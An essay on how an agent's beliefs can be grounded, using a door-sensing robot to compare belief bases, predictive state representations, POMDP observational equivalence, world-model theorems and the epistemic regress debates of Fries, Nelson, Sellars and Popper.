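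Their example uses four traces of an animal that sometimes sees food and sometimes has a screen in its way. In three of the traces it eats. In the other, food is in plain view for the last three moments, but the animal doesn't eat it. They could fit all four traces by attributing to the animal an intention to eat whenever it sees food and has previously seen food disappear. In the trace where it doesn't eat, food had never disappeared. The corresponding desire arises when the animal sees that there is no food and has seen food before, so "the agent desires what is no longer present".

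Four short traces do not rule out other explanations. The animal also eats in exactly those traces where it sees food in the first two moments, so an intention that depends on early food fits equally well. More traces would separate these two hypotheses but would still fit others, much as Dretske's learning period could not exclude every unwanted cause of a reading.

The method also applies to an agent with internal states. An internal state counts as representing the belief that p if, in every trace, it is present exactly when the agent believes p by the definition. An engineer can therefore test what a variable such as g17 represents without relying on its name. However, the test assumes the meanings of the inputs, because in the formal language each input is already an observation that some statement about the world is true. Carol can write the meter's output as the observation that the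 door is open, Dan can write it as the observation that the door is open or there is glare, and their traces will differ only in this label.

### Stored sentences

Lorini (2018), in *Rethinking Epistemic Logic with Belief Bases*, objects that the usual possible-worlds semantics does not say where the accessible worlds come from. His solution is to compute them from each agent's belief base, the set of sentences that it explicitly stores as believed. A global state (B₁, …, Bₙ, V) contains one belief base for each agent and the set V of basic facts that are true. Then:

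*A state s′ is accessible to an agent from a state s if and only if every sentence in the agent's belief base at s is true at s′.*

An agent explicitly believes a sentence if the sentence is in its belief base. It implicitly believes whatever is true in every accessible state in the context, which is the set of states compatible with the agents' common ground. The common ground is the information they all take to be public.

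Suppose the door robot's controller stores the sentence "the door is open" whenever the meter reads "open". The meter now reads "open", but the door is shut and there is glare. The accessible states are those where the door is open, with or without glare. The actual state isn't accessible, because the stored sentence is false in it. So the robot falsely believes that the door is open, and has no belief about whether there is glare. If the controller had stored "the door is open or there is glare" instead, the actual state would have been accessible and the belief true. Carol and Dan can now settle their disagreement by inspecting the robot's memory, provided they agree on how to interpret the sentences in it.

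Sentences can also describe other agents' belief bases. For example, two robots might both store "the door is open", and the first might also store that the second stores this. If it is common ground that the alarm is off whenever the door is open, both robots implicitly believe that the alarm is off, and the first implicitly believes that the second believes it too. Lorini uses an example with this structure to show how beliefs about beliefs follow from a few stored sentences. Neither robot has to perform the inference, because implicit belief, unlike explicit belief, is closed under logical consequence.

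Lorini does not require the actual state to belong to the context, so common ground can also be a source of error. Suppose the robot stores only that the meter reads "open". If the common ground includes how the meter works and that there is no glare, the robot implicitly believes that the door is open. Moses and Shoham's definition gives the robot the same belief, but Lorini's approach places the assumption in the common ground. Belief bases can also handle the robot on the grid. It can store the sentence that both squares on the right are dirty without contradiction if the context includes states in which the sentence is true.

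*Exploiting Belief Bases for Building Rich Epistemic Structures* (Lorini 2019) turns belief into knowledge by adding a condition called belief correctness. The actual state must belong to the context, and every sentence an agent stores in a state of the context must be true in that state. A state where a robot stores "the door is open" while the door is shut violates this condition. A modeller can restore correctness by removing that state from the context or by having the robot store a weaker sentence. Modellers have much the same choice when they define knowledge by sameness of local state.

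The same paper proves that belief bases and ordinary possible-worlds models make the same formulas valid, both with and without belief correctness. So this semantics adds no general laws of belief, and it doesn't make agents introspective. If the robot stores the sentence "the door is open", then the door is open in every accessible state, but what the robot stores may differ in those states. So the robot may believe that the door is open without believing that it believes this. A designer who relies on introspection axiom 4 or 5 has to impose it separately.

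Belief bases make models much smaller. A building with 30 doors has over a billion combinations of open and shut doors, but a robot's beliefs about them might take only 30 short sentences to write down. Checking formulas can be harder, however. Lorini shows that it is PSPACE-hard when the context contains every possible state, whereas checking a formula in a fully written-out possible-worlds model takes time polynomial in the size of the model and the length of the formula.

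### What gives the sentences their meaning

In Lorini's models, a sentence in the belief base is about the door because the modeller uses the same letter for the sentence and for the fact that the door is open. AgentSpeak(L) had the same problem, since an agent would behave the same way whether its belief was written as open(door) or g17. We can compute the accessibility relation from the stored sentences only after someone has specified which facts would make them true.

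Alechina and Logan, in *Computationally grounded account of belief and awareness for AI agents*, make this step explicit. They describe an agent's local state as a list of memory locations with values, and translate these values into simple statements about the world. For example, if the location for a temperature sensor has the value 20, the agent believes that it is 20 °C outside. The translation may group values together, so that any value above 20 means "it is warm". The translation works even for agents that store no sentences, such as one that merely turns right when a sensor detects an obstacle on the left.

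A value translates to the same statement whether or not that statement is true, so an agent can have false beliefs. For example, if the value "open" translates as "the door is open", the agent believes the door is open even when glare makes the sensor deliver "open" for a closed door. Two thermometers with different readings can give an agent contradictory beliefs, and a broken thermometer that delivers no value gives it no belief.

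Alechina and Logan reject knowledge defined by sameness of local state as a model of what agents believe, even though it comes from the program. They object that it is roundabout, because it requires searching other global states to find out something that depends only on the agent's own state. Their more serious objection is that it attributes too much. Suppose an agent has a certain local state in only one global state, and that global state is always followed by one in which q is true. Then the agent "knows" that q will be true next, even if nothing in its program has any bearing on q. For instance, if the door robot has a clock and the system has only one run, the robot knows everything that will ever happen. Fagin and colleagues reply that their notion is external, which concedes the point about belief.

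On the syntactic account, an agent's beliefs have only the logical properties that its program gives them. Alechina and Logan think it safe to count the consequences of an agent's rules as beliefs only if the program would derive them, and quickly enough for the model's purpose. If we inspect the agent every ten minutes, we can count as beliefs whatever its rules would produce in that time. Otherwise the model should treat each inference as a separate step.

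They illustrate the practical benefits with a vacuum-cleaning robot that has two rooms to clean. Cleaning a room uses up its battery, and its program sends it to the second room to recharge. With a theorem prover, they showed that a robot that starts in the first room with a full battery always reaches its goals after running its program three times. But in the formula they proved, reaching these goals means that the robot *believes* both rooms are clean. Under the program's rules, the robot acquires this belief about a room by performing the action "suck" there. A robot with a blocked hose would therefore also satisfy the theorem, while leaving both rooms dirty. To prove anything about the rooms, we would need a further premise that connects the action to the dirt.

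The theory does not justify the translation. Alechina and Logan acknowledge in a footnote that they assume the program uses beliefs about the outside world. If it used beliefs about its sensor readings instead, the two thermometers would not contradict each other, since one can read 20 while the other reads 25. Deciding which of these the beliefs are about is the problem of distance that arises in theories of content. The theory does at least show exactly where a justification is needed, unlike a BDI model with three unexplained relations.

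### Giving the sentences weights

A robot with several sensors will sometimes store sentences that cannot all be true. No state satisfies them all, so in the plain belief-base semantics the robot implicitly believes everything. Lorini and Rozplokhas (2025) avoid treating all such conflicts alike by giving each stored sentence a weight, either a whole number or infinity. A state's implausibility is the sum of the weights of the stored sentences that are false in it.

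Suppose the common ground includes how the meter works, and the door robot stores "the meter reads 'open'" with infinite weight and "there is no glare" with weight 2. It then drives forward, hits something, and stores "the door is shut" with weight 3.

| World | Implausibility before the collision | Implausibility after the collision |
|---|---|---|
| Door open, no glare | 0 | 3 |
| Door open, glare | 2 | 5 |
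| Door shut, glare | 2 | 2 |
| Door shut, no glare | Infinite | Infinite |

Before the collision, the most plausible world has an open door and no glare. Afterwards, the most plausible world has a shut door and glare, so the robot can work out that the door is shut and why the meter was wrong. Weighted sentences produce an ordering like Friedman and Halpern's without anyone having to rank the worlds directly.

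In Lorini and Rozplokhas's logic, an agent believes p with strength k if p is true in every state whose implausibility is at most k. This differs from defining belief as truth in the most plausible states. If an agent believes p with strength k, p would still follow after removing any stored information with a total weight of up to k. Before the collision, the robot believes with strength 1 that the door is open, but not with strength 2. After it, no state has an implausibility below 2, so the robot believes everything with strength 1, but with strength 2 it believes only what is true when the door is shut and there is glare. Lorini and Rozplokhas use the lack of sufficiently plausible states to measure disagreement within a group of agents.

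The method combines a group's beliefs by adding up the weights its members give to each sentence. This assumes the members are independent, but sensors often are not. If two robots with identical meters each store "the door is open" with weight 2, and a third has felt the door and stores "the door is shut" with weight 3, the group favours an open door by 4 to 3, even though the same glare may have caused both meters to give a wrong reading.

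The weights also need a source. Chen, Primiero and colleagues (2016), in *A computationally grounded, weighted doxastic logic*, obtain degrees of belief by counting, which a computer can at least do with a given model. They call the result subjective but computationally grounded. The door is open in two of the three worlds that produce the reading "open", which suggests a degree of 2/3. If the modeller separates sun glare from lamp glare, five worlds produce this reading and the door is open in three of them. The degree then falls to 3/5, although neither the robot nor the building has changed.

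### Assumptions, orderings and sentences

A modeller can largely convert these additions into one another. She can make the robot believe that the door is open, without believing anything about glare, by assuming that the door is never shut in glare, by ranking the world where it is shut in glare below the other two worlds with the same reading, or by having the robot store "the door is open". The practical difference is whether an engineer could find the addition in the robot.

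| Addition to the sensory state | Where it is | What connects it to the door |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption | In the model, unless the program has a rule that uses it | It is true or false of states that include the door |
| Plausibility ordering | In the model, unless the program computes it | It ranks states that include the door |
| Stored sentence | In the robot's memory | A translation chosen by the modeller |

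An assumption or ordering needs no translation because it applies directly to global states, which include the door. But an engineer can rewrite the whole controller without changing the assumption or the ordering, so both are poor candidates for what the robot itself believes. With a belief base, she changes the robot's beliefs when she changes which sentence the controller stores, as we would expect if beliefs guide action. Belief bases therefore seem the best of these definitions for a robot that someone has to build and test.

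Carol still has to explain why the stored value means that the door is open. Her translation excludes the world with a shut door and glare, while Dan's includes it, so her translation has the same effect as her earlier assumption. Shea's theory gives her a reason if we extend it to stored states this simple. A modeller who accepts the extended theory can derive the translation from the robot's history of success and compute the accessible states from its memory.

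## Whether beliefs can be built from observation alone

Carol needs a translation because the robot's stored value is supposed to be about a door, and the robot never observes the door itself. She would not need one if the robot stored only predictions about its own sensors, such as that its bumper will not register contact if it drives forward. The robot can test that prediction by driving forward and checking the bumper's reading. If such predictions could replace beliefs about doors, observation would be enough to ground everything the robot believes.

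### Predictions in place of hidden states

For a large class of environments, an agent loses nothing by making this change. In *Predictive Representations of State*, Littman, Sutton and Singh (2001) call a sequence of actions and observations a test. "Drive forward, bumper silent" is a test with one step. The prediction for a test is the probability that its observations would occur if the agent took the test's actions, given the agent's past actions and observations. A predictive state representation, or PSR, is a list of predictions for a few chosen tests, from which one can calculate the prediction for every other test.

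Their example is a system with five positions in a row. The action "float" moves it one position left or right with equal probability, except that a move off either end leaves it where it is. The action "reset" sends it to the rightmost position. The agent observes 1 if it resets the system when it is already in the rightmost position, and 0 otherwise. Immediately after a reset, a second reset is certain to produce a 1. After one or two floats the probability is 0.5, after three or four it is 0.375, and with more floats it keeps falling towards 0.2.

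An agent that remembers only its last few observations can't make these predictions, because it may have been floating for longer than it can remember. The usual solution is to keep a probability for each of the five positions. A PSR needs only two numbers, neither of which refers to a position: the probability of observing 1 by resetting now, and the probability of observing 1 by floating once and then resetting. The successive pairs are (1, 0.5), (0.5, 0.5), (0.5, 0.375) and so on. No pair occurs twice, so each one determines the next.

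After an action a and an observation o, the new prediction for a test t is:

*P(t, given a and o) = P(a and o, followed by t) ÷ P(o, if the agent does a)*

Both quantities on the right are predictions for tests, so the agent can calculate them from its old state.

Littman and colleagues prove that if a model with n hidden states describes an environment, then some PSR with at most n tests describes it too, and the prediction for any other test is a weighted sum of the predictions for these. They list each test's probability of success from each hidden state, which gives a list of n numbers per test. At most n such lists can be linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, so n tests are enough to generate the rest. For the five-position system, the construction gives five tests. Two are enough only if the agent may use a more complicated rule to update its predictions.

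The theorem shows that hidden states are unnecessary for predicting observations, but an agent still has to learn its predictions. The proof starts from a known model, and Littman and colleagues only speculated about how to learn a PSR from experience. In *Approximate Predictive State Representations*, Wolfe, James and Singh (2008) later judged that learning exact PSRs could not scale to complex systems, and they began developing a theory of approximate ones.

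### Knowledge that an agent can check

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, also preferred predictions for a practical reason. He argued in *Verification, The Key to AI* (2001) that an AI system can maintain knowledge only to the extent that it can verify that knowledge itself. The chess program Deep Blue verified its choice of moves by searching ahead, but relied on people to tune the function that scored positions. The backgammon program TD-Gammon improved its own scoring function. A database that contains "birds have wings" can't check that statement, so it can't grow beyond what its human maintainers can monitor.

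In a note written a day earlier, Sutton distinguishes verification from grounding. A robot might recognise doorways with its camera and steer by them, so its knowledge is fully connected to sensation and action. But if it fails to get through something it has classified as a doorway, it will repeat the mistake until a person corrects it. Sutton proposes attaching a test to each piece of knowledge. For example, a robot that can try to sit and measure whether it succeeded can improve its own recogniser for chairs.

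A robot that checks for chairs by sitting on them will, strictly, improve what Sutton calls its "sittable thing" recogniser, which ought to accept a sturdy table and reject a broken chair. Similarly, a robot that checks "the door is open" by driving forward will learn to recognise gaps it can drive through. If a trolley blocks an open doorway, it will count "the door is open" as a mistake. Sutton accepts this because he thinks the test specifies what the statement means. That is fine for a robot that only has to reach the next room, but the robot has verified that it can drive through, rather than the door's position.

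In *Semiotic Schemas*, Roy (2005) argues that a robot has a grounded belief that a particular cup is on the table only if the cup caused the belief and the belief supports predictions about what would happen to the cup if the robot acted. Roy thinks Harnad's account of symbol grounding supplied only the causal condition. He argues that without prediction, an inner picture of the cup would need another inner observer to interpret it.

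Roy's framework grew out of robots such as Ripley, an arm with a gripper, touch sensors and two cameras. Ripley's belief that a cup is at some location is a network of expectations. Looking there should reveal a cup-shaped region, reaching there should produce contact, and closing the gripper should produce a stable grip. If one of these expectations fails, the belief weakens. A photograph of a cup leads to similar visual expectations, but the robot expects not to be able to touch the cup it sees.

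Even so, Ripley's beliefs do not come from observation alone. A round patch in the camera image could be a ball, a flat disc or a can seen from above. In Roy's framework, the robot begins with a set of possible object types and a prior probability for each, then leans over for a side view. The types and priors may come from a designer. The causal condition also goes beyond the robot's data, since glare can produce the same expectations as an open door. A belief in a cup that doesn't exist can't be grounded in Roy's sense, though he allows that robots will sometimes have such beliefs.

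### What a Bayesian robot has to assume

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is the standard model that keeps hidden states. The agent's belief state, b, gives each hidden state a probability. After an action a and an observation o, the new probability of a hidden state s′ is:

*b′(s′) = Z(o | s′, a) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) ÷ N*

Here T is the probability that the action leads from s to s′, and Z is the probability of observing o after the action has led to s′. The sum runs over all the old states s, and dividing by N makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Unlike a PSR, this belief state is explicitly about the door. But to use the formula, the robot first needs a set of hidden states, the transition probabilities T, a sensor model Z and an initial belief state, or prior.

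To see how much depends on these, suppose that the door and the glare vary randomly, independently of each other and of their states at earlier moments. As before, the meter reads "open" if the door is open or there is glare. One engineer has a shady model of the building, in which glare is rare. Another has a sunny model, in which glare is common but people usually keep the door shut.

| | Shady model | Sunny model |
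|---|---|---|
| Door open | 50% | 10% |
| Glare | 10% | 50% |
| Meter reads "shut" | 0.5 × 0.9 = 45% | 0.9 × 0.5 = 45% |
| Meter reads "open" | 55% | 55% |
| Door open, given the reading "open" | 0.5 ÷ 0.55 = 91% | 0.1 ÷ 0.55 = 18% |

The two models predict the same readings, but the readings mean different things under each. After the reading "open", a robot with the shady model is fairly sure the door is open, while one with the sunny model is fairly sure it is shut.

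More readings won't help the robot choose between the models, because any particular series with k readings of "open" and m of "shut" has the same probability in both, 0.55ᵏ × 0.45ᵐ. If the robot starts out favouring one model, it will always favour it, and if it starts out thinking the models equally likely, it will still think so after a million readings. In the second case, on reading "open" it will give the door a 55% chance of being open, halfway between 91% and 18%.

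Models that predict the same observations are observationally equivalent. Infinitely many models are equivalent in this case, because any rates for which the door is shut without glare 45% of the time predict the same readings. They range from a model in which the door is never open and glare causes every "open" reading to one in which there is never any glare and every "open" reading is correct. The readings alone are compatible with any degree of confidence, from 0% to 100%, that an "open" reading is correct.

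The same is true if doors stay open for a while, as real ones do, instead of chance settling everything afresh each time. The sunny model is the shady model with the door and the glare exchanged, and the meter responds to both in the same way. However the door and the glare change over time, exchanging them gives a model that predicts the same readings.

### Trying the door

The natural reply is that a robot can test the models by acting. If it drives at the door, it should fail to get through 50% of the time in the shady model and 90% of the time in the sunny one. Nine failures in ten attempts would be about forty times as likely in the sunny model as in the shady one, so even a robot that had strongly favoured the shady model should probably now favour the sunny one.

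Action therefore adds a great deal, and *Predictive Representations of State* already includes it, because its tests contain actions. *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (2026) gives conditions under which an agent that learns to predict the results of its actions must recover the hidden states, up to a rotation or reflection of their coordinates. One condition is that the actions vary enough. If they vary too little, the agent may predict well while it behaves as usual but be badly wrong about the results of other actions, like a robot that never tries the door.

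However, the theorem also assumes invertible observations, which means different hidden states never look the same. The door meter violates this assumption, since three of the four worlds produce the reading "open". Adding a bumper will help only if we know what sets it off.

In the sunny model, only a shut door does. But suppose a third engineer thinks that the shady model is right about the door and the glare, and that a low trolley also stands in the doorway 80% of the time, independently of both. The trolley stops the robot but lets light through. The next table compares this trolley model with the sunny model for a robot that reads its meter as it drives at the door.

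| | Sunny model | Trolley model |
|---|---|---|
| Meter "open", robot stopped | 45% | 40% + 5% = 45% |
| Meter "open", robot gets through | 10% | 0.5 × 0.2 = 10% |
| Meter "shut", robot stopped | 45% | 45% |
| Meter "shut", robot gets through | 0% | 0% |
| Door open, given "open" and stopped | 0% | 0.4 ÷ 0.45 = 89% |

In the trolley model, 40% of attempts involve an open door with a trolley, and 5% involve a shut door with glare. The two models give the same probability to every combination of meter and bumper readings, so no series of attempts can distinguish them. Yet when the meter reads "open" and the robot hits something, the door is 89% likely to be open under the trolley model and certain to be shut under the other.

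The robot could reach down and feel for a trolley, but its touch sensor would then need a sensor model too. Further tests are still useful because each one rules out some models, and those that survive may require increasingly convenient coincidences, such as a trolley that is there exactly 80% of the time. Most people would reject the trolley model for that reason. But a preference for models without coincidences is a kind of prior that does not come from the readings.

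### What a prediction can be false about

A defender of PSRs can argue that the robot does not need to choose between the sunny and trolley models. Both give the same prediction for every test, so they correspond to a single PSR, and a robot that uses it will act as well as one that knows which model is right. Roy quotes the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who held in 1878 that our conception of an object's practical effects is our whole conception of the object.

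The defender can also explain error up to a point. Suppose glare makes the meter read "open" in front of a shut door. The robot predicts that it would get through if it moved forward, but it stays where it is. No observation ever contradicts the prediction, but it is still false, because the robot would have hit the door. A state that only predicts observations can therefore be false because of something the robot never observes.

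This works less well for probabilities. In the shady model, the correct prediction after "open" is a 91% chance of getting through. A robot that predicts 91% is not wrong when the door happens to be shut. It would be wrong only if it got through more or less often than that in the long run. The same is true of a POMDP's probabilities. To be mistaken on this one occasion, the robot has to go from "91% likely" to simply expecting to get through.

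A more serious limit is that an expectation of getting through is false in the same way whether the obstacle is a shut door or a trolley. Nothing in the robot's state distinguishes the two, so it cannot be wrong about which one it is. Now suppose that chance settles afresh at each moment whether the door is open. Nothing the robot can do now will reveal whether the door was open at noon, and the sunny and trolley models may differ on this. There was still a fact about the door at noon, and a robot with beliefs about doors could have been wrong about it. This is a reason to doubt that a difference is worth having beliefs about only if some test reveals it.

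*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) likewise holds that a world model is more than a predictor. Its definition also requires an internal model of the hidden state and of how that state gives rise to observations. Separating the state from the observations is useful when the sensors change. If an engineer adds a camera that can see the door, a robot with the sunny model will expect to see it open 10% of the time, and a robot with the trolley model will expect 50%. A robot with the PSR has no prediction, because its observations did not include the camera's readings. Models that are equivalent for one set of tests may differ for a larger set. But the robots with hidden-state models had no evidence for choosing between 10% and 50%, so if either prediction is correct, it is correct by luck.

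A state built from predictions also need not be only about observations. On Shea's theory, content depends on what explains an agent's success. The expectation of getting through could therefore represent an open door if its correlation with open doors explains how the robot keeps reaching its charger. This seems reasonable, but the content then comes from the robot's history in a building with a real door, and that history includes more than the robot has observed.

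### What a capable agent must encode

A different argument is based on what an agent can achieve rather than on its sensors. If an agent can achieve many different goals, perhaps it must have a model of its environment, whether or not its designers intended it to. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem of this kind. The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, in which the agent can get from any state to any other and the effects of actions do not change over time. It also assumes that the agent observes the state fully, chooses its actions without randomness, and achieves every goal of at most n steps with a probability at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

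Under these assumptions, someone who knows only how the agent would act for each goal can estimate the probability P that an action leads from one given state to another. For n greater than 1, the error is at most:

*√( 2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )*

The method offers the agent a choice between incompatible goals. Suppose a robot can always observe which room it is in, and we want to know how often driving at the door takes it into the next room. We tell it either to press a left button and then get through on at most k of its next ten attempts, or to press a right button and then get through on more than k. If attempts succeed half the time, the best robot presses the right button for every k up to 4 and the left button from 5 onwards. If they succeed a tenth of the time, it switches to the left button at k = 1. The value of k at which it switches therefore shows roughly what success rate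 its behaviour reflects.

The bound shrinks slowly as goals get longer. For P = 0.5 and a perfect agent, it is 0.1 for goals with n = 51 steps and 0.01 for goals with 5,001 steps. In experiments with a random environment of 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues found that the average error fell at a similar rate even though their agents failed completely at some goals. They also prove that one can't recover anything from an agent that is good only at goals about the next moment.

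The theorem doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan, and Richens and colleagues make no claim about what the agent knows. The theorem also allows little false belief, because the agent succeeds in the real environment and so the recovered model has to be approximately true. Richens and colleagues describe a variant that assumes instead that the agent acts almost optimally according to its own model. The same procedure then recovers that model, which may be false, but this argument assumes that the agent has a model.

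Full observation is the assumption that matters most for the door robot, and several 2026 papers examine what happens without it. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) shows that a weaker form of the result holds, even for agents that act partly at random, provided the goals refer to the true states of the environment. This weaker result holds even if all states look the same to the agent.

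The door example explains this apparent paradox. Suppose the robot must bet on whether the door will be open at more than three of the next ten moments. The chance of this is about 83% in the shady building and about 1% in the sunny one. To bet well in both buildings, the robot must bet differently in each, but its meter readings provide no basis for doing so. If it does bet well, the information must have come from somewhere else, such as a designer or a training process that could check the door. Cifuentes points out that when the goals refer only to observations, even a perfect agent may not need to know the underlying world.

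*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) considers agents that bet on the outcomes of tests like those in a PSR, and assumes only that they do well on average. Such an agent must distinguish two histories in its memory if they call for opposite and confident bets. A bet at even odds reveals only which outcome the agent thinks more likely. To recover its probabilities, one can offer it a choice between betting on the test and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. A robot that is 91% confident of getting through will prefer its own bet to an 80% lottery, while one that is 60% confident will prefer the lottery. Doing well on these bets therefore requires something like a PSR, but it doesn't require the right hidden states, since different hidden dynamics can produce identical observations.

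An agent that is competent at a narrower range of goals need not have as complete a model of the world. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) derives a partial model that covers the actions relevant to a limited set of intended outcomes. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) shows that an agent's behaviour does not in general determine every transition probability, because a different model can explain the same behaviour.

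Nayebi proves something close to the claim that agents who predict the same observations must share their concepts. If agents do almost perfectly on the same bets and remember no more than they need, their memories must sort histories in the same way, apart from the labels. *Math for AI safety* (2026) raises the corresponding question about hidden variables, and describes work by Wentworth and Lorell on when the variables of two equivalent models must be translatable into each other. But a translation would not necessarily tell us what the variables are about. For a robot with only a meter, the shady and sunny models translate into each other perfectly, and the translation turns "the door is open" into "there is glare".

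## Intuitive and non-intuitive grounds of knowledge

Suppose someone asks the engineer with the shady model why her robot should take the reading "open" as a sign that the door is open. She can answer that glare is rare in this building. If he asks how she knows, she can show him last year's records, and if he asks why last year is a guide to this one, she needs another reason. *The Foundations of Value, Part I* traces this regress of reasons to Aristotle, who held that it must end somewhere. Otherwise we would give reasons until we got tired, and nothing would be better established than before.

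*A Social Foundationalist Response to the Epistemic Regress Problem* (Daduya, 2025) lists the options that the Pyrrhonian sceptics left open: reasons go on for ever, run in a circle, or end in basic beliefs that need no support from other beliefs. Foundationalists choose the last option. In the version of the argument that BonJour (1978) examines, basic beliefs need not be self-evident, so long as their justification doesn't depend on any other belief.

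Popper (1959), in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, borrowed another set of three options from Jakob Friedrich Fries, an early nineteenth-century follower of Kant. We can accept some statements as dogma, justify every statement by further statements without end, or let perceptual experience justify statements too. Popper called the last option psychologism and thought that Fries had chosen it. According to Milkov (2012), in *Karl Popper's Debt to Leonard Nelson*, Popper misreported Fries, whose solution was immediate knowledge in general. This includes perception, but for Fries it also includes principles that nobody has perceived.

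### Knowledge without judgment

Kant's word *Anschauung* is usually translated as "intuition". Ross (1987), who defends Fries in *Non-Intuitive Immediate Knowledge*, explains that an *Anschauung* is the direct presence of something to the mind, as in perception. It is not a belief, unlike a hunch, which is a belief and may be wrong. Kant also recognised a pure intuition of space and time, on which he thought geometry depends. Perception and pure intuition both count as intuitive grounds.

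Kant held that intuitions give us knowledge only together with concepts. *Kantian and Neo-Kantian First Principles for Physical and Metaphysical Cognition* (2019) calls this the discursivity thesis and lists Fries among those who denied it. Leonard Nelson, who revived Fries's philosophy in the early twentieth century, denied it too. In *The Impossibility of the "Theory of Knowledge"*, Nelson (1912) gives the example of a sheet of paper on the table in front of him. He has to combine the concepts of paper and table to judge that there is paper on the table, but he needs no concepts to perceive the paper, and he counts that perception as knowledge. On his account, a judgment is true if it repeats such immediate knowledge.

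Error is therefore what needs explaining, and Nelson's explanation is that we choose how to combine concepts and sometimes choose wrongly. The robot has a similar division, where the meter simply delivers a reading, but the sentence the controller then stores can be false.

### Nelson's argument against a criterion

Nelson's text is a lecture that he gave in Bologna in 1911. Its best-known argument is that no theory can test the validity of all our knowledge:

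1. Such a test needs a criterion that separates valid knowledge from invalid.
2. If the criterion is itself a piece of knowledge, its own validity is one of the things we are trying to test.
3. If it is not a piece of knowledge, we still have to know that it is a criterion of truth before we can use it.
4. To know this, we would already have had to apply the criterion.

For example, suppose the criterion is that everybody agrees. We would have to know that agreement is a mark of truth, and by this criterion we could know it only because everybody agrees that it is. Nelson repeats the argument for obviousness and for usefulness, which he takes to be the pragmatists' criterion.

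Nelson calls the result a contradiction, which seems too strong. A notebook may contain the sentence "everything in this notebook is true", and the sentence may even be true, but it gives us no reason to trust the notebook, because a notebook full of mistakes could contain it too. Similarly, a criterion's passing its own test gives us no reason to trust the criterion. The argument for it is circular rather than contradictory, but circularity is enough to defeat a theory that was supposed to rest on no assumptions.

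Nelson's argument doesn't rule out less ambitious tests. An engineer can check the light meter by feeling the door, as long as she isn't also doubting her sense of touch. One can also use a reliable criterion without having validated it, as a coin machine does when it rejects forgeries by weight. Nelson could accept both points, because he never denied that we have knowledge, only that we can prove it from scratch.

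Nelson offers a second proof of this, and Woleński analyses both proofs in *On Leonard Nelson's criticism of epistemology*. A theory that takes no knowledge for granted can start only from concepts, which yield only analytic judgments, such as "an open door is not shut". Whether we have knowledge is a question of fact, so the answer must be synthetic, like "this door is open". But no syllogism leads from analytic premises to a synthetic conclusion, because if the concept of the subject includes the middle term, and the middle term includes the predicate, the subject already includes the predicate.

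The pragmatist Ferdinand Schiller made what is probably the best objection, and Milkov reports that Popper followed him. Schiller pointed out that we can begin with insecure assumptions and confirm them as we go along, so we never need a criterion that is certain in advance.

Nelson's argument can also be turned against his own solution. He places the test of a judgment in immediate knowledge, which is not a judgment and so does not start a new regress. However, the claim that judgments are true when they agree with immediate knowledge is itself a judgment, and we can ask how he knows it. He would presumably reply that our having knowledge is a fact that needs no proof. The encyclopedia entry *Nelson, Leonard (1882–1927)* describes direct cognition, in his philosophy and Fries's, as neither needing nor having justification. This is uncomfortably close to dogma, although what he accepts without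 argument is not a statement.

### Whether perception can be a reason

In 1956 the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars attacked the idea of immediate knowledge as "the myth of the given". He argued that a bare sensation cannot justify a belief, because nothing follows from it. If something does follow from a state, he argued, that state must involve concepts, and its ability to justify a belief then depends on other things the perceiver knows. Daduya defends foundationalism but considers a version of Sellars's argument the strongest critique of it.

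Both halves of the dilemma apply to the robot. A voltage on the wire from the meter implies nothing about doors. The stored sentence "the door is open" does have implications, but glare can make the controller store it when the door is closed, so anyone who relies on it needs to know something about glare.

Sellars argues that knowledge can't begin with more cautious reports, such as "the door looks open". In his example, a tie seller named John calls a blue tie green under his shop's new electric light, and his friends teach him to say only that it looks green. But John can understand "looks green" only if he already knows what it is for a tie to be green and in what light one can tell. Popper makes the related point that "I see that this table here is white" is no more secure than "this table here is white", because it makes a claim about the speaker that is just as open to tests.

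Ross's account of perception suggests a reply. When we cite a perception, we invite others to look at the object, and looking at it can show that we were wrong. Ross agrees that perception does not consist of statements, but does not think it has to. A photograph of a party contains no statements either, but it can be evidence of who was there. This seems right, and it counts against the view that only something with conceptual content can support a belief. But a photograph is evidence only for someone who knows how cameras work and what the guests look like, so Sellars's point about background knowledge still holds.

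Donald Davidson, who also required believers to understand that they may be wrong, drew the stricter conclusion in 1983 that only a belief can be a reason for a belief, and that sensations merely cause beliefs. On this view, beliefs are justified by how well they fit together. But beliefs can fit together perfectly and still be false, as they would for a robot with the sunny model in the shady building. Davidson answered that in the simplest cases a belief is about whatever usually causes it, so most of anyone's beliefs must be true. This answer raises a version of the disjunction problem, since doors, glare and bright light are all among the usual causes of the reading "open".

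In 1994, John McDowell looked for a middle way. He agreed with Sellars that a bare sensation cannot justify anything, but thought Davidson had cut thought off from the world. In his view, perception involves concepts even before we make any judgment. We see *that the door is open*, and this can be our reason for believing it. The experience isn't itself a belief, because two equal lines with arrowheads can look unequal even to people who know they are equal.

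When all goes well, McDowell's perceiver has a factive reason for her belief, meaning one that guarantees its truth. She sees that the door is open, whereas a person fooled by glare only seems to see it. Their reasons differ even if their internal states are the same. The definition of knowledge by sameness of local state rules out this difference, since it implies that two agents in the same local state have the same knowledge. McDowell's account better fits the way people ordinarily talk about seeing, but it applies only to creatures with concepts, so it does not resolve Sellars's dilemma for the simple door robot.

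### Accepting a statement by decision

Popper gave up the search for a justification in experience. He agreed that we become aware of facts only by observing them, but denied that this awareness justifies any statement. Even "here is a glass of water" goes beyond what anyone experiences, because "glass" and "water" denote things that behave in lawlike ways. Similarly, calling a door open implies that a hand would meet no resistance in the doorway, and would have met none a moment ago.

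Scientists test theories against what Popper called basic statements, which report that something observable is present at a particular place and time, so that other people can check them. We can test any basic statement further by deriving consequences from it. Logic doesn't determine where to stop, so we stop by deciding to accept a statement. Popper admitted that statements accepted this way resemble dogmas, but considered the dogmatism harmless because we can always resume testing.

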